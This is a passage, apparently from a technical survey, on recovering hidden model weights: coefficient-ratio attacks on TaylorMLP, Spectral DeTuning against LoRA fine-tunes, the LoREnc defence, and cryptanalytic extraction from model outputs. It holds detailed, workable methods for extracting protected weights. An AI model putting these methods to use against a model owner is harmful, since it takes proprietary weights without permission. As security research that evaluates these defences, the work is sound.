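In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Phi-2 on labelled data from the four benchmarks. Average accuracy was 7.8% for Mistral-7B and 9.8% for Phi-2, compared with 46.1% and 38.8% for the original models. On MMLU, the retrained Mistral-7B scored 12%, about half the score expected from guessing. Scores this low suggest that the training itself failed, so they are poor evidence of how hard the weights are to relearn.

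The second experiment used distillation, training the damaged Llama-3-8B to imitate the original model's outputs. Afterwards its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 257 (the paper also gives 266), compared with 12.72 for the original and 12.75 for TaylorMLP. Given a passage to continue, the distilled model repeated a single meaningless word.

An owner can learn little from this test because the training was too short. It made one pass over 35,600 pieces of text, apparently in batches of 64, or about 560 steps. The learning rate started at 0.00001 and fell steadily towards zero. At each step, the training algorithm, AdamW, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so each weight could move by only about 0.003 in total. Random starting weights in models like this often have a magnitude of around 0.02, so most of the protected weights could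 not have reached their original values even if every step had moved them in the right direction.

Wang and colleagues also claimed that TaylorMLP naturally blocks low-rank adaptation (LoRA), because LoRA needs the original weights. But LoRA needs the original weights only for the matrices it adapts. Hu and colleagues applied it to attention matrices, all of which TaylorMLP publishes. Gradients can also pass through the protected layers during training, because the polynomial that replaces the activation has simple derivatives.

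### How ratios of coefficients reveal the weights

Yang and colleagues noticed that every coefficient belonging to the same weight contains that weight as a factor. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels it. For orders 1 and 2,

Θ₁ / (2Θ₂) = Act′(z0 + b) / Act″(z0 + b).

The left side contains only published numbers, and the right side is a known function of a single unknown, z0 + b. A standard numerical method such as Newton's, which improves a guess step by step, can solve for z0 + b. Subtracting the published z0 from the solution gives the bias b, and one more division gives W.

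In the example above, the adversary sees Θ₁ ≈ 0.4638 and Θ₂ ≈ 0.0756, whose ratio Θ₁/(2Θ₂) is about 3.068 before rounding. The adversary looks for a point where SiLU's first derivative is 3.068 times its second. One solution is z0 + b = 1. The slope of SiLU at 1 is 0.9277, so W = 0.4638/0.9277 = 0.5.

A second solution near −2.9, where the slope is −0.0911, would make the weight about −5.09. The next coefficient rules it out, because Θ₃ would then be about −0.0268, but the published value is −0.0257. This gap of over 4% is much larger than the rounding error in the published numbers.

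All the weights leaving one hidden neuron share the same z0 + b, so the adversary needs to solve only one equation per neuron. In Llama-3-8B, a protected neuron has 4,096 unknown weights and one unknown bias. At order 8, the owner publishes 36,864 coefficients that depend on these unknowns, or about nine for each.

Neither paper mentions that the weights are easier to recover in Llama and Mistral models. Their MLPs have no biases, so b is zero and z0 + b equals z0, which the owner has published. The adversary can therefore compute W = Θ₁/Act′(z0) with one division per weight, without solving an equation first. In the example, they would read z0 = 1 from the file and divide 0.4638 by 0.9277. This fails only where the slope of the activation is zero or nearly zero, and there the adversary can use a coefficient of another order instead.

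### What the attack recovered

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on six models from Meta's OPT and Llama 2 families. They used a desktop computer with 20 processor cores and no graphics processor, and estimated the cost from the rental price of a similar machine. They counted a weight as recovered if its error was under 1%.

| Model | Protected weights | Recovered | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
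| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 s | $0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 117 s | $0.05 |
| OPT-2.7B | 839 million | 99.82% | 188 s | $0.07 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.15 billion | 99.88% | 418 s | $0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.44 billion | 100% | 319 s | $0.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.83 billion | 100% | 571 s | $0.22 |

The attack failed on a few weights because of rounding. Ratios of derivatives become very large where the derivative in the denominator is close to zero, as SiLU's second derivative is for inputs near ±2.4. Several derivatives are also tiny when the input is far from zero. In both cases, small errors in the coefficients have a large effect. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by calculating with more digits than language models normally use.

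The counts in their results suggest that the attack fails on whole neurons. In OPT-125M it missed 768 weights, exactly the number of outgoing weights from one hidden neuron. In OPT-2.7B it missed 1,512,960, which is 591 neurons with 2,560 weights each. An adversary could leave those neurons as polynomials and run the rest of the model at full speed.

None of these six models is among the three that Wang and colleagues protected. The Llama 2 results are the most relevant, because Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B have the same kind of MLP. The OPT results are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues describe their method for smooth activations such as SiLU and GELU, but Meta's OPT models use ReLU, which has a corner at zero and no curvature elsewhere. Yang and colleagues also converted every hidden neuron, including those with widely varying z that TaylorMLP would leave in plain form. Converting every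 neuron doesn't help the adversary, because the coefficients come from the same formula whether or not the series is accurate.

Yang and colleagues measured errors in the weights but did not report how well the rebuilt models answer questions. Every weight in the rebuilt Llama 2 models was correct to within 1%, so a large loss of quality would be surprising.

Rebuilding the weights soon saves more time than it takes. The earlier estimate that this happens after about 1,090 tokens assumed that the adversary would otherwise run the protected model at order 8. Compared with running it at order 4, recovering the weights saves only 0.103 seconds per token, so it takes about 3,100 tokens to make up the time spent on recovery. At order 2, it takes about 8,600 tokens, or perhaps 6,500 words. All three estimates are rough because the timings come from different models and hardware.

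### Why the first tests missed it

In both experiments, Wang and colleagues discarded the coefficients and tried to relearn the missing weights from data. This tests whether training can find 1.31 billion unknown numbers, but an adversary who has the released model also has 11.8 billion coefficients calculated from those weights by a published formula. Wang and colleagues did not try to solve that formula for the weights in either experiment. A designer who gives the adversary the whole release, as the weight-recovery game does, has to consider how much about the weights can be computed from the coefficients alone.

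Even without the coefficients, the adversary has a better option than retraining the whole model. *Extracting Model Weights*, a GitHub project by ThatE10, outlines an attack that uses only a layer's inputs and outputs. Because V is public, the adversary can choose inputs x and compute the activated values Act(Vx). The layer's output is W times those values, and the adversary can read it on their own machine. This gives linear equations in W, which least squares can solve with enough different inputs, at least one per unknown neuron.

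ThatE10 reports an average difference of 0.0000017 between the true and recovered weights. This is one developer's unreviewed result, and the project's description doesn't name the model tested. The equations leave out the bias b, so they apply directly only to models without biases. But the linear algebra is standard, and it doesn't depend on the choice of coefficients. In a model without biases, any scheme that publishes V and lets the user see the output of W will reveal W, however well it disguises the released numbers.

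### Later use of the same coefficients

Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a repaired version. Adding random noise to the coefficients would make the ratios less exact, but it would also disturb the model's outputs, and an adversary could reduce the noise by averaging the ratio over the thousands of weights that share a neuron. A repair would also not protect any model already released in this form.

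Li and colleagues nevertheless built on the method to prevent model merging, in which someone averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base to combine their skills. Their scheme, MergeBarrier, replaces MLP weights with Taylor coefficients, as TaylorMLP does, and applies a shared rotation to two of the matrices in each attention layer. The rotation changes those weights but cancels out when the model runs.

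They first tested TaylorMLP alone. The adversary replaced each protected layer with the corresponding layer of the public base model, Llama-2-13B, and then merged as usual, without trying to recover the hidden weights. Across all the tests, the merged models' average score was about 87% of what it was without protection. In one case, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 62% to 55%. When the released model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the hidden weights may be so close to the public weights that the adversary can use those instead.

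Li and colleagues claim that recovering the weights from the coefficients is infeasible, partly because the problem has more unknowns than equations. But for a neuron in Llama-3-8B at order 8, the count above gives 4,097 unknowns and 36,864 equations. They also argue that cutting the series short adds noise, which turns recovery into learning with errors, the problem of finding a secret from linear equations that each contain a small random error. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard. But cutting the series short changes the layer's output, not the published coefficients, each of which still equals W · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z0 + b)/n!, apart from rounding. Yang and colleagues had already recovered almost every weight despite the rounding, in work that Li and colleagues do not cite.

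MergeBarrier also separately protects the attention weights by rotating them, and the ratio attack does not affect this rotation. When Li and colleagues tested the rotation alone, merged models kept about 46% of their unprotected average score, compared with 12% under the full scheme. An adversary who recovered the MLP weights from their coefficients would therefore face roughly the weaker, rotation-only defence.

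## Recovering a base model from several fine-tuned versions

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) introduced Spectral DeTuning, an attack that uses several models fine-tuned from the same base to recover the base model's weights, even if the owner never published them in any form. Breaking TaylorMLP, by contrast, took only one released model.

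Suppose an owner keeps a base model private and publishes several versions of it, each fine-tuned with LoRA. After merging, a weight matrix in version i is

W_i = W + M_i,

where W is the base matrix and M_i is the LoRA update, whose rank is at most r. The adversary has W₁ to W_n but neither W nor the updates. To win, they must produce matrices whose distances from the base matrices, added up over all the fine-tuned layers, come to less than a stated error.

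Much of the base model may already be public, because LoRA often changes only some of a model's matrices. The others are identical in every version, so the adversary can find them by comparing versions and needs the attack only for the matrices that changed. When Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, they changed four attention matrices in each block and left the MLPs, which hold most of the weights, as they were.

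### Why one version is too few

For example, a base matrix could have 1, 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, written (1, 2, 4) for short. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of nonzero entries on its diagonal. Three rank-1 updates, each adding 3 to a different diagonal entry of the base, give the versions (4, 2, 4), (1, 5, 4) and (1, 2, 7).

An adversary who has only the first version can subtract any rank-1 matrix from it to get a possible base, so there are infinitely many candidates. The true base (1, 2, 4) fits the first two versions, but so does (4, 5, 4), which differs from each of them in one entry. The third version rules out (4, 5, 4), which differs from that version in all three entries and would need an update of rank 3.

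For larger matrices, we can count equations. A square matrix of side d and rank r has r(2d − r) free parameters. With n versions the adversary has nd² equations, one for each published number, and d² + nr(2d − r) unknowns. There are at least as many equations as unknowns when

n ≥ (d / (d − r))².

For d = 4,096 and r = 64, the right side is about 1.03, so one version is too few and two meet the minimum. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee recovery, though, because some of the equations overlap. Subtracting one version from the other removes W and leaves M₁ − M₂, which can be written in many ways as the difference of two rank-r matrices. This leaves 2r² parameters undetermined, or 8,192 in this case.

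Three versions are enough if the updates are independent, meaning that no update's rows or columns can be built from those of the others. Suppose W + X fits all three versions as well as W does. The columns of M₁ − M₂ span a 2r-dimensional space, and if that difference is split into two rank-r matrices, their columns must lie in this space. The columns of X must therefore lie in it too. The same argument applies to versions 1 and 3 and to versions 2 and 3. Only the zero vector lies in all three spaces, so X is zero and W is the only solution.

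In *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models* (2024), Block, Srinivasan and colleagues proved a similar result while studying how to train models that adapt well to new tasks. In their linear model, each task's matrix is a shared matrix plus a symmetric low-rank update. With unlimited data and independent updates, three tasks are enough to determine the shared matrix, whatever the rank of the updates, as long as the matrices are large enough.

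### How Spectral DeTuning works

Knowing either W or the updates gives the other by subtraction, so Spectral DeTuning alternates between estimating each:

1. Take the average of all the versions as a first guess for W.
2. Subtract the guess from each version, and estimate M_i as the closest matrix of rank r to the difference.
3. Subtract each estimated M_i from its version, and average the results to get a new guess for W.
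4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Step 2 uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered by size. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank r. For a diagonal matrix, this means keeping the r entries furthest from zero.

In the example, the average of the three versions is (2, 3, 5), which is too high by 1 in every entry. Subtracting this average from the first version gives (2, −1, −1). The largest piece of this difference is (2, 0, 0), and subtracting that piece from the first version leaves (2, 2, 4). The same steps turn the other two versions into (1, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 5). The three results average about (1.33, 2.33, 4.33), so the error has fallen from 1 to a third. Each further round divides the error by three, and after ten rounds it is below 0.00002. In a real model, each update changes nearly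 every entry, so the adversary cannot spot the changes by eye, but the SVD works in the same way.

The method can get stuck on a poor answer when r is large. Horwitz and colleagues therefore start with updates of rank 1 and double the rank whenever progress stalls, until it reaches r. With this schedule, over 95% of layers in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less, compared with under 40% without it.

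The adversary doesn't need to know the ranks in advance. The difference between two versions has a rank of at most r_i + r_j, so comparing every pair gives a set of inequalities, and the adversary takes the smallest ranks that satisfy them all. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on hundreds of combinations and got the right ranks every time. The same comparison can expose a version with a different base. When they added a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set based on 1.5, its difference from every other model had full rank.

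### What the experiments recovered

Horwitz and colleagues tested the attack on three public models so they could compare the results with the real base weights. They collected 15 fine-tuned versions for each test and repeated every experiment ten times, each time with a random selection of those versions.

Each version of ViT, an image classifier, was fine-tuned on a different dataset. The Stable Diffusion versions were personalised models that other people had published on the website CivitAI. Horwitz and colleagues trained two sets of Mistral-7B versions themselves. They trained the first set on example conversations, then trained further from it on human preferences to produce the second. The table shows the typical error per weight, calculated from their average errors. It also shows the error from using one version, or the average of all the versions, as the guess.

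| Model | Rank | Versions used | One version | Average of versions | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 16 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, conversations | 64 | 12 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, preferences | 64 | 8 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹² |

These errors are small enough to win the weight-recovery game. For a typical 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the Mistral conversation set, one published version is about 0.19 away from the base, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The recovered matrix is about 0.00002 away, well below the 0.001 threshold that Yang and colleagues suggest.

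The recovered models also behaved like the originals. Images from the recovered Stable Diffusion differed from the real base model's images by 0.009 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, compared with 0.514 for a single fine-tuned version. The attack works without training data and without running the model, and it took under five minutes for Mistral-7B on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

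Horwitz and colleagues average the logarithm of each layer's error, so the few layers where the attack failed have little effect on the reported figure. For one Stable Diffusion run, they also reported the plain mean squared error, which was 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, only about 45 times smaller than the error from averaging the fine-tuned versions. By the logarithmic measure, it was more than ten billion times smaller. Their formal definition of success adds up the distances over all layers, so the failed layers would dominate the total.

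### What makes recovery fail

The attack needed 5 to 12 versions, although three are enough in principle when the updates are independent. Some of its failures are therefore probably due to the method rather than a lack of information. With five versions of ViT, the typical error was about 10⁻⁸ for rank-8 updates but 0.004 for rank-32 updates, which is roughly what plain averaging would achieve. (A second set of results with the same label has a much smaller error at rank 32, perhaps because it used more versions.) ViT's matrices are 768 by 768, so rank-32 updates are still small enough for three versions to determine the base. A better algorithm might succeed where this one fails, and Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer versions.

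Full fine-tuning is a more fundamental obstacle because its updates can have any rank. Every matrix is then a possible base, and the adversary can do little except average the versions. If the updates are independent and have mean zero, averaging n versions divides the mean squared error by n. But averaging the 12 Mistral conversation versions divided it by only about 4. Each was trained on a random 80% of the same dataset, so their updates probably share a component that averaging can't remove.

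The updates don't need to have very low rank. By the equation count, four versions are enough when the updates have half of the full rank, and 100 versions are enough when they have 90% of it. In practice, the method may need many more versions at such ranks, or may not work at all.

Noise also limits recovery. *Triple Component Matrix Factorization* (2024) studies a related problem, in which each matrix is the sum of a shared part, an individual part and errors in a few entries. In general there are infinitely many ways to separate the three, but exact separation is possible if they have "little overlap". Noise in every entry is harder to remove, and ordinary rounding may already add enough of it to hinder the adversary. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, rounding can change a weight near 0.02 by up to 0.00006, more than the typical change of 0.000046 in the Mistral conversation versions. The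 tiny errors in the table suggest that Horwitz and colleagues worked with more precise numbers, and they don't report a test with added noise. But if the base itself was stored in bfloat16, a close enough estimate can be rounded to the exact original value.

Finally, the attack cannot separate the base from a change that all the versions share. Suppose the owner secretly changes the original weights W to W + S and then fine-tunes every version from W + S. The adversary recovers W + S but cannot tell W and S apart from the releases alone. This may protect the exact original weights, but the adversary still gets a working model that the owner didn't publish.

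### Withholding a shared part

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024, but they suggested changing the training so that an attacker would need an impractical number of versions. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that withholds something from every version, and tests it against Spectral DeTuning.

LoREnc removes the four largest components of the SVD of the base matrix W, together called L, and publishes W − L. To compensate, it adds L to each version's update, M_i, and takes the SVD of the sum. The owner keeps the four largest components of L + M_i as a secret key in a TEE and publishes the rest. Adding the published base, the published update and the key gives exactly W + M_i. On Stable Diffusion, this added less than 1% to the number of weights, the computation and the running time on a phone, although Ahn and colleagues timed only the middle part of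 the network.

The weights that Spectral DeTuning recovered stayed far from W however many versions the adversary had. Ahn and colleagues also tried random keys unrelated to the base, and these failed. This is expected from the algebra, because a separate low-rank change to each version is one more low-rank update, which the attack can remove. L stays hidden because it is missing from everything the owner publishes. But this also makes the test easy to pass, since the most that Spectral DeTuning can recover from these files is W − L, which the owner has already published.

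Fine-tuning the incomplete base is a more informative test. Removing L lowered Stable Diffusion's CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, from 0.267 to 0.118. Training on 100,000 examples raised it to 0.231. This recovers about three quarters of the loss, though Ahn and colleagues describe the score as far below the original. Removing 64 pieces instead of four limited the score to 0.187 but increased running time on the phone by 28%.

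LoREnc also gives little protection against a paying customer who controls the device. To run a version, the device combines the published weights with the key, which gives the same result as W + M_i. A customer who can read the keys or the restored weights in memory has an ordinary fine-tuned version, and with several of these can run Spectral DeTuning as before. Ahn and colleagues assume that the TEE keeps the keys safe, treat key leakage as outside their scope, and claim practical resistance rather than proven security.

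### Defining security for several versions

Infinitely many base models can be consistent with one published LoRA version, but publishing two more versions can leave only one possible base model. A proof or test that covers a single release therefore doesn't establish whether publishing another is safe. The game variant with repeated calls to Release doesn't cover this case either.

In a suitable game, the owner would train W, fine-tune it n times and give the adversary all n versions, and the adversary would try to recover W. The security claim would have to state the largest n it covers, the rank of the updates and how they were trained. Every version the owner has released from the same base counts toward n, even if each went to a different customer, because customers can pool their copies.

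## Recovering weights from a model's answers

Users can see a released model's answers however well the release scheme disguises its weights, so every usable release gives at least black-box access. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore treat obfuscated public models, prediction APIs and encrypted inference as one setting. An attack that uses only answers works against all of them, which limits the protection any scheme can provide. If the model runs on a customer's own machine, the customer can also send numerous or strange-looking queries without anyone noticing.

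Cryptanalytic extraction treats the weights like the secret key of a cipher and the inputs like messages that the attacker chooses. It relies on the fact that a ReLU network's output changes linearly with the input except at the points where a neuron switches on or off.

### Reading weights from the bends

An adversary who queries the earlier network, 3·ReLU(2x − 1), at x = 0, 0.25, 1 and 2 gets 0, 0, 3 and 9. The first two answers lie on the flat line y = 0 and the last two on y = 6x − 3. These lines cross at x = 0.5, where the neuron switches on and the slope changes by 6. No query can reveal that this 6 came from the original weights 3 and 2, but the adversary can use 6·ReLU(x − 0.5), which gives the same output for every input.

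An input at which a neuron's sum is exactly zero is a critical point. Three queries measure the change of slope there:

[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε,

where Δ is a direction and ε a small step. On a straight stretch the result is zero. In the example, with x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, it is (0.6 + 0 − 0)/0.1 = 6.

If the model has several input variables, the adversary repeats this measurement in several directions. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 1) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. The point (0.5, 0.5) is critical.

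1. A step along x₁ gives 3 × |2| = 6.
2. A step along x₂ gives 3 × |−4| = 12, so the second weight is twice the size of the first.
3. A step along both at once gives 3 × |2 − 4| = 6. If the weights had the same sign it would give 18, so their signs differ.

The weights are therefore proportional to (1, −2). Because the neuron's sum is zero at (0.5, 0.5), the bias on the same scale is 0.5. The adversary now has the neuron's "signature", its weights up to an unknown factor. They still need to find the factor's sign, but not its size.

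### Settling the signs and peeling off a layer

A neuron with weights (1, −2) and bias 0.5 switches at the same inputs as one with weights (−1, 2) and bias −0.5, but it is on where the other is off. In a network with a single neuron, the output is flat where the neuron is off. In a larger network, other neurons add slope on both sides, so the adversary can't use flatness to tell which side is off. The 2020 attack generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

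Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with a technique they call the neuron wiggle. Starting from a critical point, the adversary changes the input slightly, in a direction that affects the target neuron much more than the others. The neuron passes this change on toward the output only if it is on at the new input. The adversary therefore tries both directions and takes the one that changes the output more as the "on" side. A single comparison can be wrong, so they combined the evidence from 200 critical points per neuron.

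Once the adversary has recovered a layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. They repeat this until only the last layer remains. That layer has no activation function, so they can recover it by solving linear equations.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because the adversary can't choose their inputs freely. A neuron that is off at a critical point outputs zero, so the measurement doesn't reveal the weight attached to it. The adversary can fill these gaps by combining measurements from different critical points. If one gives (1, −2, ?) and another gives (?, 4, 6), dividing the second by −2 makes the shared entry match, and the merged signature is (1, −2, −3).

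*Beyond Scalar Probes* describes a more severe problem called insufficient rank. Near a given input, the earlier layers may reduce all possible changes in the input to fewer independent directions than the target layer has inputs. Some combinations of weights then have no effect that the adversary can measure near that input, and the neuron's signature may remain unknown.

### What the attacks of 2020 and 2023 recovered

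The largest network in the 2020 experiments had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters, and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Carlini and colleagues extracted it in under an hour with about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. The largest error in any weight was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, up to the usual reordering and rescaling, compared with about 0.29 for an earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues. Extracting a smaller network, with hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, took about 370,000 queries.

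The assumptions behind these results favor the adversary, who knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and receives the model's raw scores, computed with 64-bit arithmetic. Most deployed models use less precise arithmetic, and many services return less detailed answers.

In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested the neuron wiggle and two related methods on a much larger classifier. It had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million parameters, and was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

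The researchers assumed they already had the signatures, so this was not a full extraction. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that existing methods could not find signatures beyond about the third hidden layer. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, the best earlier implementation had recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer after 36 hours, even when given the correct first three layers. The signs were also less certain than they had seemed. When Liu and colleagues repeated the sign test on the 1.2-million-parameter network with a budget of a million critical points, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong.

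### Attacks that see only labels

Many services return only a label, such as "dog" or "car". *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the designers of four earlier attacks had all described returning only labels as a defence. The paper presents the first attack that gets past this defence, at least in theory.

The label changes somewhere on the line between a "dog" input and a "car" input. The adversary queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Forty halvings locate the change to within a trillionth of the original distance. Many such points trace out the decision boundary, the surface that separates two labels. In a ReLU network, this surface consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off.

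Suppose a classifier with two inputs answers "yes" when ReLU(x₁) + x₂ is above 1. Its boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative and the sloping line x₁ + x₂ = 1 where x₁ is positive. The bend at (0, 1) is a critical point of the neuron. One bend is not enough to determine the neuron's weights, but in a classifier with more labels, the same neuron would bend other boundaries at other points on the line x₁ = 0, and two points determine a line. The adversary's main difficulty is working out which bends belong to the same neuron.

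The attack by Chen and colleagues takes on the order of n · 2^(n² + n + k) steps for n neurons in k hidden layers. With two layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten. Chen and colleagues reported extracting networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but none had more than four hidden neurons, according to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024).

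Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues proposed a faster attack, whose running time they claimed grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. To find a neuron's sign, their method starts at a bend, walks along the boundary in two directions, and measures how far it gets in each before a neuron in a later layer switches on or off. The shorter walk tends to be on the side where the target neuron is active.

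The 2024 experiments on trained networks also relied on white-box access to carry out the walk, as Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) explain in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The program calculated the boundary's orientation from the weights and read the neurons' states directly. An adversary who sees only labels would have to estimate both, which would take many more queries and introduce errors. The 2024 team later added a fully black-box demonstration, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

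The same three researchers had already disputed the claim about speed in a CRYPTO 2026 paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They argued that the attack's assumptions become less realistic in deeper layers, and that the number of queries needed to satisfy them can grow exponentially with depth. Their remedy is to look for a neuron's missing weights in the bends that the next layer causes.

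Their newer attack also finds signs without walking. At each bend, the boundary has one orientation where the neuron is on and another where it is off. The neuron's weights affect only the "on" orientation, so across many bends, its alignment with those weights varies more than that of the "off" orientation. The adversary can check this using bends they have already collected. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each, the method found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5 from 50 bends per neuron, while the walking method uses 100 to 1,000.

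Ito and colleagues describe their complete attack as the first on trained, deep ReLU networks that uses only the labels a network returns. It recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, except for neurons that never or almost never switch on. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random numbers rather than images, so the figure doesn't measure how well the copies would classify real digits.

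### Deeper networks and unknown architectures

In 2025, Liu and colleagues extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, using only raw scores. They dealt with insufficient rank by combining measurements from several regions of the input space. They also found that earlier attacks sometimes misclassified neurons in deeper layers as neurons in the target layer, and they filtered out those deeper neurons.

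The extracted networks' outputs were within 0.036% of the originals on 73% of the input space. The remaining errors come from a small number of weights. In layer-by-layer tests on the MNIST network, where each attack started from correct earlier layers, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.71% of the weights that can affect the output. About a quarter of inputs depend on at least one of the 19 weights they missed. More queries can find some of the missing weights but not all. If a neuron switches only at inputs where an earlier neuron is off, the weight between them never shows up at a critical point, though it may affect the output elsewhere.

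Those tests took about 209 million queries and two hours on a desktop processor. The same tests on a CIFAR-10 network of the same depth and width took about 884 million queries and 28 hours. That network has about 25,000 parameters, a quarter as many as the one that took 3 million queries in 2020. It needed more queries mostly because it has more layers.

Hiding the architecture doesn't stop extraction either. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess a layer's width, starting at one neuron and adding one at a time, and run part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in one zero for each extra neuron. In one test, the quantity they used to detect these zeros fell by about seven orders of magnitude as soon as the guess was too high. On an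 MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, they recovered both the widths and the weights in 44 minutes with about 8.4 million queries. The output error was at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

An attacker can recover the architecture of convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, in a similar way. These networks slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. Each position of the kernel acts like a neuron whose weights are zero outside a small patch. From the size and spacing of these patches, the attacker can work out the size of the kernel and how far it moves at each step. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the architecture of every network they tested, whether it returned raw scores or labels. The full attack on raw scores took about 1.5 million queries and under three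 minutes for one small network with two convolutional layers.

The difficulty of recovering weights also depends on the activation function. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero, so a neuron that is "off" still passes on a weak signal. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of a Leaky ReLU network and none in the ReLU version. Leaky ReLU did not make recovery easier for every layer and architecture, and their tests used inside access to the networks.

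The basic method doesn't apply to smooth activations such as the sigmoid, because they have no bends, but this doesn't make smooth networks safe. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a sigmoid network determine its weights up to trivial changes, although his proof gave no practical way to compute them. By 2026, researchers had adapted cryptanalytic extraction to several activations besides ReLU, and one of their papers appeared at CRYPTO that year.

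The table compares attacks on trained networks. In every attack the adversary received the model's answers, and in all but Shen and colleagues' attack it also received the architecture. The column on inside help shows what else the adversary received.

| Attack | Answers used | Hidden layers | Inside help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw scores | 1 of 128 neurons | None | All weights, to about 10⁻⁹ |
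| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Raw scores | 8 of 256 | Weights known up to sign | All 2,048 signs |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | Internal states, used to find signs | 935,370 parameters |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Raw scores | 8 of 8 | None | Error up to 0.036% on 73% of inputs |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Raw scores | 2 of 64 | None | Widths and all weights |
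| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 6 of 16 | None | Over 98% agreement on random inputs |

The attacks without inside help stop at roughly 100,000 parameters. Llama-2-7B has about 70,000 times as many, and a different architecture.

### The last layer of a language model

The final layer of a large language model is much easier to recover than the rest. It turns a list h of d hidden numbers into one score for each entry in the model's vocabulary by computing y = Wh, with no activation function. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 vocabulary entries but a hidden width d of only 4,096, so all the lists of scores it can produce lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace. The adversary can find that subspace from the scores alone.

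For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, a hidden width of 2, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden list h = (2, 1) gives the scores (2, 1, 3), and h = (1, 4) gives (1, 4, 5). The third score is always the sum of the first two. An adversary who collects many answers finds that each is a weighted sum of the same two answers, and concludes that the hidden width is 2 without seeing h.

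For a real model, the adversary does this in three steps:

1. Collect the scores for more than d varied prompts and make each list of scores a column of a matrix Y.
2. Compute the rank of Y, which is the hidden width d.
3. Use the singular value decomposition to find a matrix U whose d columns span the same space as the columns of Y.

Then W = UG for some invertible d × d matrix G. The scores can't determine G, because replacing W with WG⁻¹ and h with Gh leaves every score the same. For Llama-2-7B, W has 131 million weights, about 2% of the model, and G has about 17 million unknown entries. If a service returns log-probabilities instead of raw scores, all the scores in an answer are shifted by the same unknown constant, which the adversary can remove by subtracting one word's value from all the others.

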